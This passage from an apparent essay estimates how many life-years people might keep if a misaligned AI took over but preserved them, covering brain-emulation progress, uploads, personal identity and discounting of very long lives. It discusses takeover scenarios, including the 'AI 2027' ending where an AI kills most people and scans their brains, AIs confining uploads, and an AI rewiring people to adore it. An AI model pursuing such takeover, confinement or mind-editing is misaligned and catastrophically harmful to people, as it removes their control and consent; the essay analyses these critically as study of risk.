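| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 860,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Single circuits and reflexes |
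| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 610,000 | Complete | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | About 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | About 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

The worm is the clearest case of a wiring map that hasn't led to an emulation. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and forty years later the most complete model of the worm in a virtual body includes 136 of its 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the effects across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. None of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed included the worm's neuropeptides, which carry many of these signals.

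The fruit fly has gone better. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of its whole brain in which every neuron adds up its inputs, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. Only the connections and the number of synapses in each come from measurement, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Another program predicted which connections excite and which inhibit, and all the neurons share the same threshold and timing. The modellers fitted one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using the fly's known response to sugar. The model nevertheless got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the report that gives this figure.)

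In March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The result was less impressive than it looked. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined Shiu's model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns it into instructions such as "walk" or "turn left". Controllers in the body, which can already produce walking, carry out these instructions. Eon's engineers set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and they acknowledge that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

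Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is faithful. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a simple script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video by making the fly groom when it is dusty, eat when it tastes sugar, and otherwise walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that another group soon supported this point by using a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a virtual fly's body.

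A newer map, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs and wings, so modellers should be able to rely less on ready-made controllers. People have already used it to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. He also points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring fixes much of what they do, whereas learning drives much of what mammalian cortex does. An upload of a person would have to capture what that person had learned, and even a perfect simulation of a fly's feeding and grooming wouldn't test this, because both are instincts.

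The next mouse projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Mapping a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The median respondent to the 2024 survey expected a worm emulation around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

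Those dates are a poor guide to progress under AI custody, since a superintelligence could do in a few years what the survey's respondents expect to take human laboratories a century. It could also test its methods on as many animals as it liked. But it could not recover information that a preserved brain no longer contains. So the survey's probabilities matter more here than its dates, at least for anyone preserved by today's methods.

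### What an AI would get out of it

Christiano estimates that keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth of an AI's resources, but his estimate assumes much better computers than today's. The largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 86 billion neurons, with wiring estimated from medical scans. It used 14,012 graphics processors and ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. If each processor drew 300 watts, the simulation needed about 4 megawatts, or about 40,000 times the power a human body uses.

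Even with hardware as efficient as the brain, most of the saving from uploading people would come from not having to preserve the Earth, because uploads need only a computer, which could be anywhere.

Preserved brains need even less. At about 1.3 litres each, eight billion would fit in a cube 220 metres on a side, not counting their containers. The containers don't need electricity. One participant in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that they lose around 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so they need topping up only every few days or weeks.

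Nesov suggests that an AI might use the fewest resources to preserve existing people by digitising them all, then running them as software or rebuilding their bodies when it was more convenient. The AI could then start industrial growth on Earth at once, avoiding a delay that, by his estimate, would put another galaxy out of reach every few years. This would remove much of the conflict between sparing people and the rapid growth that Greenblatt considers the greatest danger to them. But their survival would then depend on the AI keeping a promise after it had taken everything they could live on.

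A kinder use of storage would be to preserve people who die before an AI that wants to cure them has worked out how. About 63% of 80-year-olds would die during a ten-year wait for rejuvenation. If the AI preserved everyone who died and 40% eventually came back (the survey's median, used for want of a better figure), an 80-year-old's average remaining life would rise from about 530 years to 880, provided that those who came back were still the same people.

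If the AI sold copies of a scan to several buyers, the copies might lead very different lives, because each buyer would decide whether to run their copy and in what conditions.

### Running free, running confined and never running

If scanning works and the AI holds an accurate emulation of everyone, the number of life-years people gain depends on whether the AI runs the emulations, and how fast. An emulation that runs at s times the speed of a brain for T years gives the person sT years of life. A century of running would give about eighteen months of life at a sixty-fifth of normal speed, or a thousand years at ten times normal speed.

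Being run as software gives a person more years of life only if running the program produces experience. *Biostasis* describes a dispute over whether it is enough to compute what the brain's relevant parts do, or whether the hardware itself must have the same physical interactions as a brain. If the hardware must have them, an upload on an ordinary computer would behave like a person but experience nothing, and the AI would need to build special hardware to keep anyone alive this way.

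In the best outcome, uploads could act much as people do now. They could talk to whomever they liked, make things, control robots in the physical world, change their surroundings and ask the AI to stop running them. All of this would still depend on the AI's permission. With backups, they could live the very long lives shown in the earlier tables.

The AI might instead run people inside an environment that they can't leave or alter from outside. Nesov mentions that people might have no direct access to the physical world, which would make them harmless without any change to their minds. Such a place could be large and pleasant, and years spent there are still years of life. But the AI or a buyer would set its limits, and the residents might have no way to end their stay. An owner who wanted people exactly as they were in the 2020s could even reset them every evening, so that they never remembered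 a previous day there. The formula would still count a thousand years of this as a thousand life-years.

Or the AI might store the scans and never run them. Then s is zero, and so is the number of life-years, however long the storage lasts. Storage can only preserve the chance of living later. A patient who spends ten years under a general anaesthetic and dies without waking has not had ten more years of life in any sense that matters to them, and a stored scan has even less activity than an anaesthetised brain.

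In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a misaligned AI kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains, and the AI keeps the copies for study or possible revival, but it has revived no one by the end of the scenario. Everyone alive at the takeover has died because of it, so the outcome is extinction unless the AI later runs the scans, even though it might be described as preserving humanity. The quality of the scans is also doubtful, because the robots would have to reach about 93,000 bodies a second to get to all eight billion within a day, before decay had gone too far.

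Even a small chance of revival could still add many expected life-years. If a stored person has a 1% chance of coming back for 1,400 years, the scan is worth 14 expected life-years. At a little under 3%, it is worth 40, as many as the person lost when the AI killed them. But even 3% may be too high, because the AI in this scenario would have to want to revive people it had deliberately killed.

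## Whether a revived or uploaded person is the same person

Suppose an AI destroys Ana's brain to scan it, then runs the scan for 1,400 years. On an impersonal view, those years count no matter who lives them. For a presentist, they count only if the upload is Ana. If it isn't, Ana died in the scanner, and the upload is a new person who exists only because the takeover ended in custody. Like Cleo, that person has no weight under presentism or necessitarianism, so on those views uploading Ana gains nothing over extinction. Ana would have been better off if the AI had ignored her, since she had about 40 years of ordinary life left.

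Backups raise the same problem. The 140,000-year lifespan in the earlier table applies only if someone restored from a copy is the same person who died. If the restored person is someone else, the backup doesn't benefit the person who died.

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatment and uploading could mean that most of a living person's expected well-being lies in the far future. For uploading, their argument works only if the upload is related to the original person in whatever way makes survival worth wanting.

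### A conscious upload could still be somebody else

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the person whose brain it came from. He thinks an upload would probably be conscious. To argue for this, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness would then have to vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.

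Replacing one neuron with an artificial one seems very unlikely to switch off consciousness. If consciousness instead faded as more neurons were replaced, there would be people who had lost all visual experience, for example, but sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible, so he concludes that consciousness would remain. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious could reply that people might be that wrong about their own experience. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do.

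Even a perfect, conscious upload might not be Ana. If she had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but killing Ana would still end Ana's life. Philosophers call the two qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same).

### What survival might consist in

On a *biological* view, Ana survives only as long as her brain or body does. This fits the ordinary judgement that a patient who loses all her memories is still the same patient. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that, on a similar view about what matters in survival, reviving a preserved brain could be worthwhile even if its memories were gone.

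On a *psychological* view, survival depends on memories, intentions and character. Few people remember much of being five, so defenders usually require only an overlapping chain of such connections, as when Ana at 80 remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 20. The connections also need the right kind of cause, so an actor who learned Ana's diary by heart wouldn't become Ana.

*Closest-continuer* theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, if it is close enough. Others believe that identity depends on a *further fact*, such as a soul, beyond the body and psychology. On that view, nobody could tell from a description of the scanner whether Ana came out of it.

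Parfit thought it was a mistake to focus on identity. He imagined a surgeon putting the two halves of a woman's brain into two new bodies, each of which wakes up with her memories and character. She can't be identical to both, because they aren't identical to each other. But if only one half had survived, it would have been natural to say that she had survived, and it is strange to think that she dies if both halves survive. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, whether it leads to one future person or several. On this view, Ana could have everything worth wanting in survival without being identical to anyone afterwards.

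The table applies these views to the routes an AI might use, assuming that uploads are conscious and accurate.

| | Revival of the same brain | One destructive scan | Several equally good copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view | Ana survives, even without memories | Ana dies | Ana dies |
| Psychological view | Ana survives if enough memories remain | Ana survives | Ana can't be all of them |
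| Closest-continuer view | Ana survives | Ana survives | No copy is the closest |
| Parfit's view | As good as survival if enough memories remain | As good as survival | As good as survival |

### Gradual replacement and a single scan

Chalmers gives one argument that a person survives destructive uploading and one that he doesn't. In the second, someone scans a man named Dave without harming him. The original, BioDave, goes home to his friends and possessions, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and that the upload, DigiDave, is a copy. Destroying BioDave wouldn't change DigiDave, so if DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how killing the original could make him Dave.

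A closest-continuer theorist can answer that DigiDave becomes the closest continuer once BioDave is gone. A drawback of this answer is that whether someone survives depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the case as fission, like Parfit's divided brain, so that Dave survives as both.

To argue for the optimistic view, Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until none of the original is left after 100 months. If Dave dies during the process, either one of the replacements killed him or each killed him a little. The same reasoning applies to ever smaller steps, and ordinary brains lose neurons all the time. Chalmers finds it very plausible that Dave survives, especially if he stays conscious throughout. The surgeons could then work faster, over hours, minutes or seconds, and the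 limit is replacing the whole brain at once. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, it is hard to say why he wouldn't survive an instant one.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks over many years is still the same ship, whereas a replica built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would survive destructive uploading too, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

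Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two procedures are equivalent with respect to personal identity. They intend this as a defence of scan-and-copy, but a pessimist could accept the equivalence and conclude that neither procedure preserves the person.

That conclusion would also be a problem for the biological route. If doctors replaced neurons as they died, most of the original ones would be gone by the end of a 1,400-year life. Anyone who thinks gradual replacement kills would have to explain why living replacements are safer than electronic ones. Defenders of the biological view can answer that the new cells become part of the same living organ, but they still have to explain why it matters that the parts are alive if electronic ones do the same job.

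For uploaded people to count as survivors on as many views of personal identity as possible, an AI would therefore have to upload them gradually, while they are awake. The AI in *AI 2027* instead scans the brains of people it has killed.

### What philosophers think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of academic philosophers on whether a person survives when a digital emulation replaces their brain. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer to this question and to one about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter.

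| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

About a thousand people answered the uploading question. Many of them had volunteered for extra questions, so enthusiasts were overrepresented, but correcting for this and for respondents' gender and specialism makes little difference. The question didn't distinguish gradual from instant replacement, the distinction Chalmers cares about most.

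On personal identity, 43.7% of philosophers favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological one and 14.9% a further fact. Psychological views are much more popular than the belief that people survive uploading. Doubts about whether an upload would be conscious probably explain some of the gap. Fewer philosophers think that a person would die in a teletransporter, which produces a living brain, than think that a person would die by being uploaded. Philosophers who thought that AI systems could be conscious were also more likely to think that people would survive uploading (a correlation of 0.36).

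### Copies, long delays and edited minds

The standard thought experiments involve one careful scan, but an AI in control could do stranger things.

Suppose two buyers purchase the same scan of Ana and both run it. On a closest-continuer view, the first copy might be Ana until the second buyer switches on an equally good one in another galaxy. The first copy then stops being Ana, although nothing about it has changed and it may never learn that the other exists. Parfit's view avoids this result, because Ana's relation to each copy is the same whether or not there are others. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue more generally that if identity is just psychological continuity that happens to lead to one person, we should care about the continuity even when it leads to several.

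Even a delay of a billion years matters less than how much information about the person survives. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and none of the main views of personal identity limits how long a coma can last. For a stored scan, the delay adds no doubts beyond those about an ordinary destructive scan. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct a dead person from medical scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony. But any "memories" it guessed would come from the AI rather than the person's life, so even on a psychological view they would lack the right kind of cause.

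The AI could also run several uploads from scans of a preserved brain and later revive the brain itself. An optimist about uploading would say that the person had survived several times over, while a pessimist would say that only the revived brain was the original person.

Now suppose the AI leaves Ana in her own body but edits her brain, without asking, so that she adores the AI. On the biological view she has plainly survived. On the psychological view she has probably survived too, since she keeps her memories and most of her character. The case is stronger if the change is slow. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete overhaul of how they think, if each stage was reasonably continuous with the last. So the AI could turn Ana into a devoted supporter over ten years, and she would survive on all of these views.

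Most people would still think the edit was a terrible thing to do to her. A presentist could count the edited years and give them a low quality weight, but would then have to choose between the standards of Ana before the edit, who would be horrified, and those of Ana afterwards, who would say she had never been happier.

### What Soares and Greenblatt count as death

Greenblatt argued in an essay for Redwood Research that AIs might keep copies of people to trade with aliens. In reply, Soares says the ordinary concept of death becomes unreliable if the alien buyers receive several copies of someone, start running them billions of years later or distort their minds first. He expects most versions of the plan to include a step that most people would call death. He accepts that this could happen, but considers it too exotic and too much like death to mention when warning the public about AI.

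Greenblatt's test depends instead on what the affected person would accept. He counts uploading someone without consent as death unless they would be fine with it on reflection. An upload that nobody ever runs counts as death. He also counts a change made without informed consent as death if the person would consider it as bad as dying, or if it gives them wildly different preferences. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone to approve of it.

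Soares and Greenblatt mostly agree about distorted copies and rewired people. They disagree about cases where an AI kills someone to scan them, runs the upload in good conditions, and the person would have been glad of it after thinking it over. By Soares's standard, this includes a step that most people would call death, but by Greenblatt's, the person hasn't died. Greenblatt admits that such cases are messy, but says that counting every upload made without consent as a death wouldn't change his estimates much, because keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources.

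Reflection could give different answers for different people. One commenter on the essay expects most people would eventually choose to be uploaded if the alternative was a much poorer life in a shelter, but doubts this is real consent when the AI arranged the choice. Another thinks many religious people, who hope their souls will live on, would rather die than become software in an alien zoo. The test also has to use the judgement people would reach without the AI's interference, or the AI could pass it by editing them until they approved.

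Greenblatt's rule has two drawbacks for counting life-years. First, a person can accept a procedure and still not survive it. If the biological view is right, someone who happily accepts uploading dies. Second, the rule counts an upload as death when the person strongly dislikes what happens afterwards, so a thousand years of misery would count as zero when it should count as a large negative number. The rule does suit Greenblatt's purpose of estimating how many people would suffer something at least about as bad as dying. Soares's standard suits public warnings because it follows what most people mean by "dying". Someone adding up life-years has to ask separately whether the person survives and how good the years are.

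### How many times to count a copied person

If an AI runs several copies of Ana, a presentist could ignore them, count them as one life, or count them all. Suppose there are three copies and each lives for 1,000 years. In the last column, one of the three is miserable, and each of its years is as bad as a year of either other copy's life is good.

| How to count | Three good lives | Two good lives and one miserable one |
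|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because the copies are new people | 0 | 0 |
| Once, by taking the average | 1,000 | 333 |
| Every copy in full | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The biological view implies that the copies don't count. Parfit's view seems to imply that every copy counts in full, since Ana has the same reason to care about each. But then an AI could kill everyone except Ana, run eight billion copies of her for 1,400 years each, and produce as many life-years as it would by curing the whole population. A presentist who accepted this way of counting would bring back much of totalism, with copies in place of new people.

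Averaging prevents this, but it oddly implies that running a second copy can worsen Ana's prospects even when neither copy loses anything. If one copy lives for 1,000 good years and the AI then runs a second for 100 good years, the average falls from 1,000 to 550.

Some philosophers compare a person to a book. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes the token, like one printed copy, from the type, like the novel itself. He argues that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that it may still be worthwhile. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object like a novel, which can have many instances. He thinks the leading theories of personal identity rule this out, because they treat minds as particular, concrete things. If people were like novels, two copies of Ana would count as one person. The total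 benefit would still be uncertain, because it is unclear whether she would benefit from a second simultaneous life. The comparison doesn't help here, since a novel doesn't benefit from a second printing.

Counting each original person once seems the best choice for a main estimate, because the gain then doesn't depend on how many copies an AI makes. The choice is partly a matter of convenience, since the argument that extra copies are new people applies equally to the first copy. Miserable copies should still count in full, because averaging welfare across a person's thousand copies would let an AI torment one of them while barely lowering the total.

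### Putting a number on the doubt

Suppose Ana thinks there is a probability p that an upload would be her. If uploads live for 1,400 years on average, being uploaded gives her 1,400p expected years. The table shows how large p must be for an immediate destructive scan to give her more expected years than staying in her body. It uses the figures by age from the earlier section on life-years.

| Age | If no cure for ageing is coming | If rejuvenation arrives in ten years |
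|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 99% |
| 50 | 2% | 94% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 38% |

If she uses the survey's figure of 27.5% for p, she should accept the scan at any of these ages when no cure is coming and refuse it when a cure is ten years away. The best plan is usually to wait and accept a scan only when dying, because she then has hardly any ordinary life left to lose.

In an earlier estimate, preserving everyone who died during a ten-year wait raised an 80-year-old's average remaining life from 530 years to 880, if 40% of those who died came back. If everyone who came back did so as an upload, with the same 27.5% chance that uploads are the original people, the average would be only about 630 years.

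Using the survey this way is questionable, because the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that their results are a guide to the truth, since it isn't clear that philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth. The 27.5% also probably reflects some respondents' doubts about whether uploads would be conscious. Multiplying it by a separate probability that uploads are conscious would then count those doubts twice.

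Ordinary probabilities also change with evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence could change this one. Chalmers expects most people to become convinced once their friends have gone through gradual uploading and seem unchanged. But an upload that wasn't Ana would insist that it was as sincerely as one that was, so an AI could perfect the scanner and still be no closer to knowing whether the upload was Ana.

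There may be no fact about whether an upload is the same person. If survival comes in degrees, 27.5% could mean that an upload preserves about a quarter of what matters, and Ana could count on roughly 385 years' worth of survival. If 27.5% is instead the probability that she survives, she has that chance of 1,400 years and otherwise gets nothing. The averages are the same, but a cautious person would much prefer the first.

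The gamble is worse for the population as a whole. If the AI uploads eight billion people, the expected total is about 3 trillion life-years. But if the same theory of identity is true for everybody, the actual total is either 11 trillion or zero, so the large number of people doesn't reduce the risk.

Very long lifespans make even tiny probabilities look decisive. If backups give an upload a life expectancy of 140,000 years, a 1% chance that the upload is Ana is worth 1,400 expected years, as many as a guaranteed cure for ageing. Someone could believe that the upload is almost certainly a different person and still find that it accounts for most of the expected years. It is safer to report the years from uploading separately from the years people would live in their own bodies, and to state the assumed chance that a person survives uploading.

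## How much a very long life is worth to the person living it

In every total so far, each year of life has had the same value, however far off it is and however many years come before it. On that rule, 1,400 further years are worth 35 times as much to Ana as 40. She might reasonably disagree, because the year 3000 may matter less to her than next year, and a tenth century of life may add less than a fifth decade.

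### Discounting for time

Pure time discounting gives a future year less weight only because it is later. At a constant rate ρ, a year that begins t years from now has a weight of e<sup>−ρt</sup>. Ana's chance of being alive then is e<sup>−mt</sup>, where m is her yearly risk of death. The value of her remaining life is the product of the two, summed over all future years, which is 1/(m + ρ). Discounting at rate ρ therefore lowers that value by the same amount as adding ρ to her yearly risk of death.

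The table gives the values in years lived now. Bostrom uses the last three rates.

| Discount rate per year | 40-year life | 1,400-year life | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 583 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 33 | 175 | 5.3 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 1.5 |

A discount rate matters once it is comparable to the annual risk of death, which is only 0.07% after a cure. Even a rate of 0.1% removes more than half of the ratio. At a discount rate of ρ, no life can be worth more than 1/ρ years. At 3% this limit is 33 years, so extending a life from 1,400 to 14,000 years adds less than one year to its value, and tiny chances of enormous lifespans add almost nothing.

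A late cure is worth very little at such discount rates. With ρ added to both hazards in the earlier formula for a delayed cure, the ratio at 3% is 1.5 if the cure takes ten years and 1.09 if it takes forty. Without discounting, the ratios are 27 and 13.5.

Even these ratios are a little too high. The 40-year figure assumes a constant risk of death, which overstates how many people die young. Discounting makes this error matter more because it barely reduces the value of the early years. If everyone without a cure lived exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23 discounted years at a 3% discount rate instead of 18, and the ratio for an immediate cure would fall from 1.8 to 1.4.

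### Diminishing value of extra years

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. One explanation is that the extra years are worth less to them than the years they would be risking. He models this with the function

u(x) = x<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ)

where x is the amount of life and γ is the curvature. When γ is zero, every year counts the same. Studies of how people value length of life suggest an exponent of between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom's middle value for γ is 0.26, which makes the exponent 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it 2<sup>0.74</sup>, or 1.67, times as good, so a person should want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking the bet.

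For the running example, this curve gives a ratio of 35<sup>0.74</sup>, or about 14. Bostrom's low and high values for γ, 0.15 and 0.35, give 21 and 10.

The ratio of 14 applies only to someone who doesn't discount future years at all. In his full model, set out in an appendix on diminishing marginal utility, Bostrom applies the curve to years already discounted for time and adjusted for quality. With a 3% discount rate and years of equal quality, the ratio is 1.8 before the curve is applied and about 1.5 after.

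Using both adjustments may also count the same attitude twice. A survey respondent who cares less about later years will seem to get less from a longer life, so a curve fitted to their answers can include some of their impatience.

The result also depends on the curve's starting point and shape. Bostrom starts the curve at the present. If it starts at birth instead, Ana has already passed its steepest part by age 30, and the ratio is 19. An alternative function that Bostrom tests, which levels off completely, would give a ratio below 7 for undiscounted years, but this is only a rough indication because he calibrated the function for discounted years. The surveys can't show which curve is right after the first century of life, because no respondent has lived through a second century.

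Ana's refusal of the coin flip might not show anything about how much she values extra years. She could think that a life twice as long would be twice as good and still refuse to risk the one she has. The curvature would then describe her caution about gambles, and a guaranteed 1,400 years would be worth 35 times as much to her as a guaranteed 40.

### Whether lateness matters in itself

Parfit (1984) imagines a man called Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future just because it is nearer, even when he knows the facts and is thinking clearly. Parfit holds that on every plausible theory of self-interest, we should discount for uncertainty but not for distance in time itself. The main uncertainty about Ana's later years is whether she will be alive, which the hazard m already covers. Bostrom likewise leaves the uncertainty about survival out of his discount rate.

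An annual discount rate of 3% looks moderate over a normal lifetime but is extreme over a very long one. Ana would have to treat a year of life a thousand years from now as worth about three microseconds of life today, or ten seconds at a rate of 1.5%. She would also have to discount suffering, so 1,400 years of torture would be only 1.8 times as bad for her as 40 years.

Impatience varies too much to supply a discount rate, though a defender might argue that anyone who claims to count Ana's interests should use her own priorities, and that she, like most people, is impatient. Bostrom describes a swimmer who means to get into cold water and keeps putting it off. Explaining this by constant discounting would require a rate of around 50% a minute. Ana's priorities will also change as she ages. At 900, she will care a great deal about reaching 901, and it is hard to see why her preference at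 30 should overrule that one.

Governments do use positive rates. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the UK government set its rate of pure time preference at 0.5%, the median answer in a survey of experts. At that rate, the ratio would be 5.3. However, the government uses the rate to compare the welfare of people alive now with that of people alive in the future, which is a different question from how one person should weigh the parts of her own life.

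The most interesting defence of bias towards the near concerns people who live forever. If they don't discount the future at all, they can always do better by saving a treat for later, so they never have it. In *Value in Very Long Lives*, Greene (2017) thinks this may justify a slight bias towards the near for such people, though not the much stronger bias that real people show. Ana doesn't need even the slight bias, because her 1-in-1,400 chance of dying each year is already a reason not to postpone everything.

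The best rate of pure time discounting for someone's own welfare is probably zero. Ana may have other reasons to care less about her later years.

### Whether seventy years is a full life

On one view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer is not significantly better. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, since pouring more into a full cup achieves nothing. It differs from the idea in medical ethics that everyone deserves a fair share of years. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably grow to match, but on the full cup view a life would still be full at about 70.

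The full-cup view would remove nearly all of the gain from a cure. Ana can expect to live about 37 of the 40 years between ages 30 and 70 without a cure, and 39 with immediate rejuvenation, so the multiplier would be less than 1.1. The view also implies that an 80-year-old would gain nothing from a cure and lose nothing in extinction, and the second implication is much harder to believe.

Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with age. Old people today often have several illnesses, less independence, friends who have died and little to look forward to. More years in that condition may be worth little, but this doesn't show that years at 90 would be worth little to someone with healthy friends and the health of a 20-year-old.

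He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to lose time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. The study can't show whether these patients would have wanted another thousand years, but their reluctance to give up time, even in poor health, is good evidence against a sharp limit at 70.

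### Weakening ties to a distant self

Another reason to give later years less weight is that Ana at 1,000 might have little in common with Ana at 30. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan argues that the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be when it comes and how strongly certain relations connect the person now with the person then. These relations include direct psychological connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs, and overlapping chains of them. He adds continuity of consciousness, which would give someone a reason to fear being tortured later, even if they would lose every memory first.

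McMahan uses the account to explain why a fetus loses less by dying than a young adult does, even though it loses more years. The fetus has almost no psychological connection to the adult it would become. By the same reasoning, Ana now has a strong interest in being alive at 40 and perhaps only a faint one in being alive at 1,000. On McMahan's view, she has no self-interested reason to want an upload of her to live on, because he requires the connections to run through the same working brain tissue.

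Gustafsson and Kosonen show what happens if the connection weakens at a steady rate. If each year of Ana's life keeps a fraction w of its connection to the year before, and the fractions multiply, an endless life of equally good years is worth w/(1 − w) years to her now. The last column combines this weakening with the usual risks of death.

| Connection kept each year | Value of an endless life | Ratio of the 1,400-year life to the 40-year life |
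|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 35 |
| 99.9% | 999 years | 15 |
| 99% | 99 years | 3.3 |
| 97% | 32 years | 1.8 |

The arithmetic is the same as for pure time discounting, but here a year counts for less only if Ana has changed by the time it comes. People seem to think this way. In the first two studies in *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, participants who felt more connected to their future selves applied smaller discounts to future money and good days at work. This explains some of people's impatience but doesn't show that it is reasonable.

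Gustafsson and Kosonen also defend this kind of discounting against the philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose objection assumes that a person should always care equally about welfare that is equally far in the future. Suppose someone knows on Monday that they will lose many of their memories on Thursday. They can sensibly care more on Monday about their welfare on Wednesday than they will care on Wednesday about their welfare on Friday, even though each is two days away.

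Small differences in the rate of change have large effects over centuries. *Book review*, an online review of the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases*, disagrees with her claim that people should care equally about all of their future selves. The reviewer considers a self ten years away perhaps 75% "me", and says this is often hard to distinguish from not discounting at all. But if the loss compounds, retaining 75% a decade is a discount rate of 2.9% a year, and the ratio is 1.8.

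But the loss may not compound forever. Some traits could last a thousand years, and someone who thinks continuity of consciousness matters might always give her future self some weight. Suppose the connection fades at 3% a year but levels off at a tenth of its original strength. The ratio is then 8.3 instead of 1.8, and most of the longer life's value comes from the tenth that never fades.

If continuity is what matters, and any unbroken chain of psychological connections is enough, there is no reason to discount the later years of a very long life. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that Parfit wavered over whether the chain or the direct connections matter.

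Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that improvements in later life could also offset the fading. If Ana kept 99% of the connection each year and life became 1% better each year, the improvement would almost cancel the fading. But after 1,400 years, a year would have to be more than a million times as good as one today.

*Stacking time-relative interests* (2019) raises the problem of how to add up the interests one person has at different times. Ana has a weak interest now in being 901, but when she is 900 she will have a strong one. If both count, her later years regain most of their value. McMahan's treatment of prenatal injury suggests an answer. An injury to a fetus can be serious because it frustrates strong interests the person will later have, whereas death prevents those interests from arising. By this reasoning, extinction frustrates only the interests Ana has when the AI kills her,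 so her later years keep their reduced weight.

### Glannon and his critics

Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, goes further and concludes that a life much longer than today's would be undesirable, because its earlier and later mental states would be so weakly linked. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarises the argument as the claim that a longer biological life would not bring a correspondingly longer psychological one, and could end in the loss of personal identity. On this view, if Ana's body lasted 1,400 years, she would not remain the same person throughout.

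The argument needs a psychological theory of identity. *What sort of person could have a radically extended lifespan?* continues the debate in which Sauchelli makes this point. On a biological theory, the 1,000-year-old woman is still Ana however much she has changed. Many psychological theories also allow this, because they require only an overlapping chain of memories. Greene describes a stricter possibility from the philosopher David Lewis, on which a man who lives as long as Methuselah may be many persons who share overlapping stretches of one life.

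Even if Glannon is right about identity, his conclusion doesn't follow, because his view gives Ana no reason to refuse the cure. If she gradually becomes someone else, the later years are worth nothing to her, but they don't make the earlier ones worse. If nobody remained the same person for more than 200 further years, the cure would still give Ana an average of 186 years as herself, nearly five times what she would have without it. A presentist can't count the remaining centuries, because they belong to someone who did not exist at the takeover, and that is a good reason to use a smaller multiplier.

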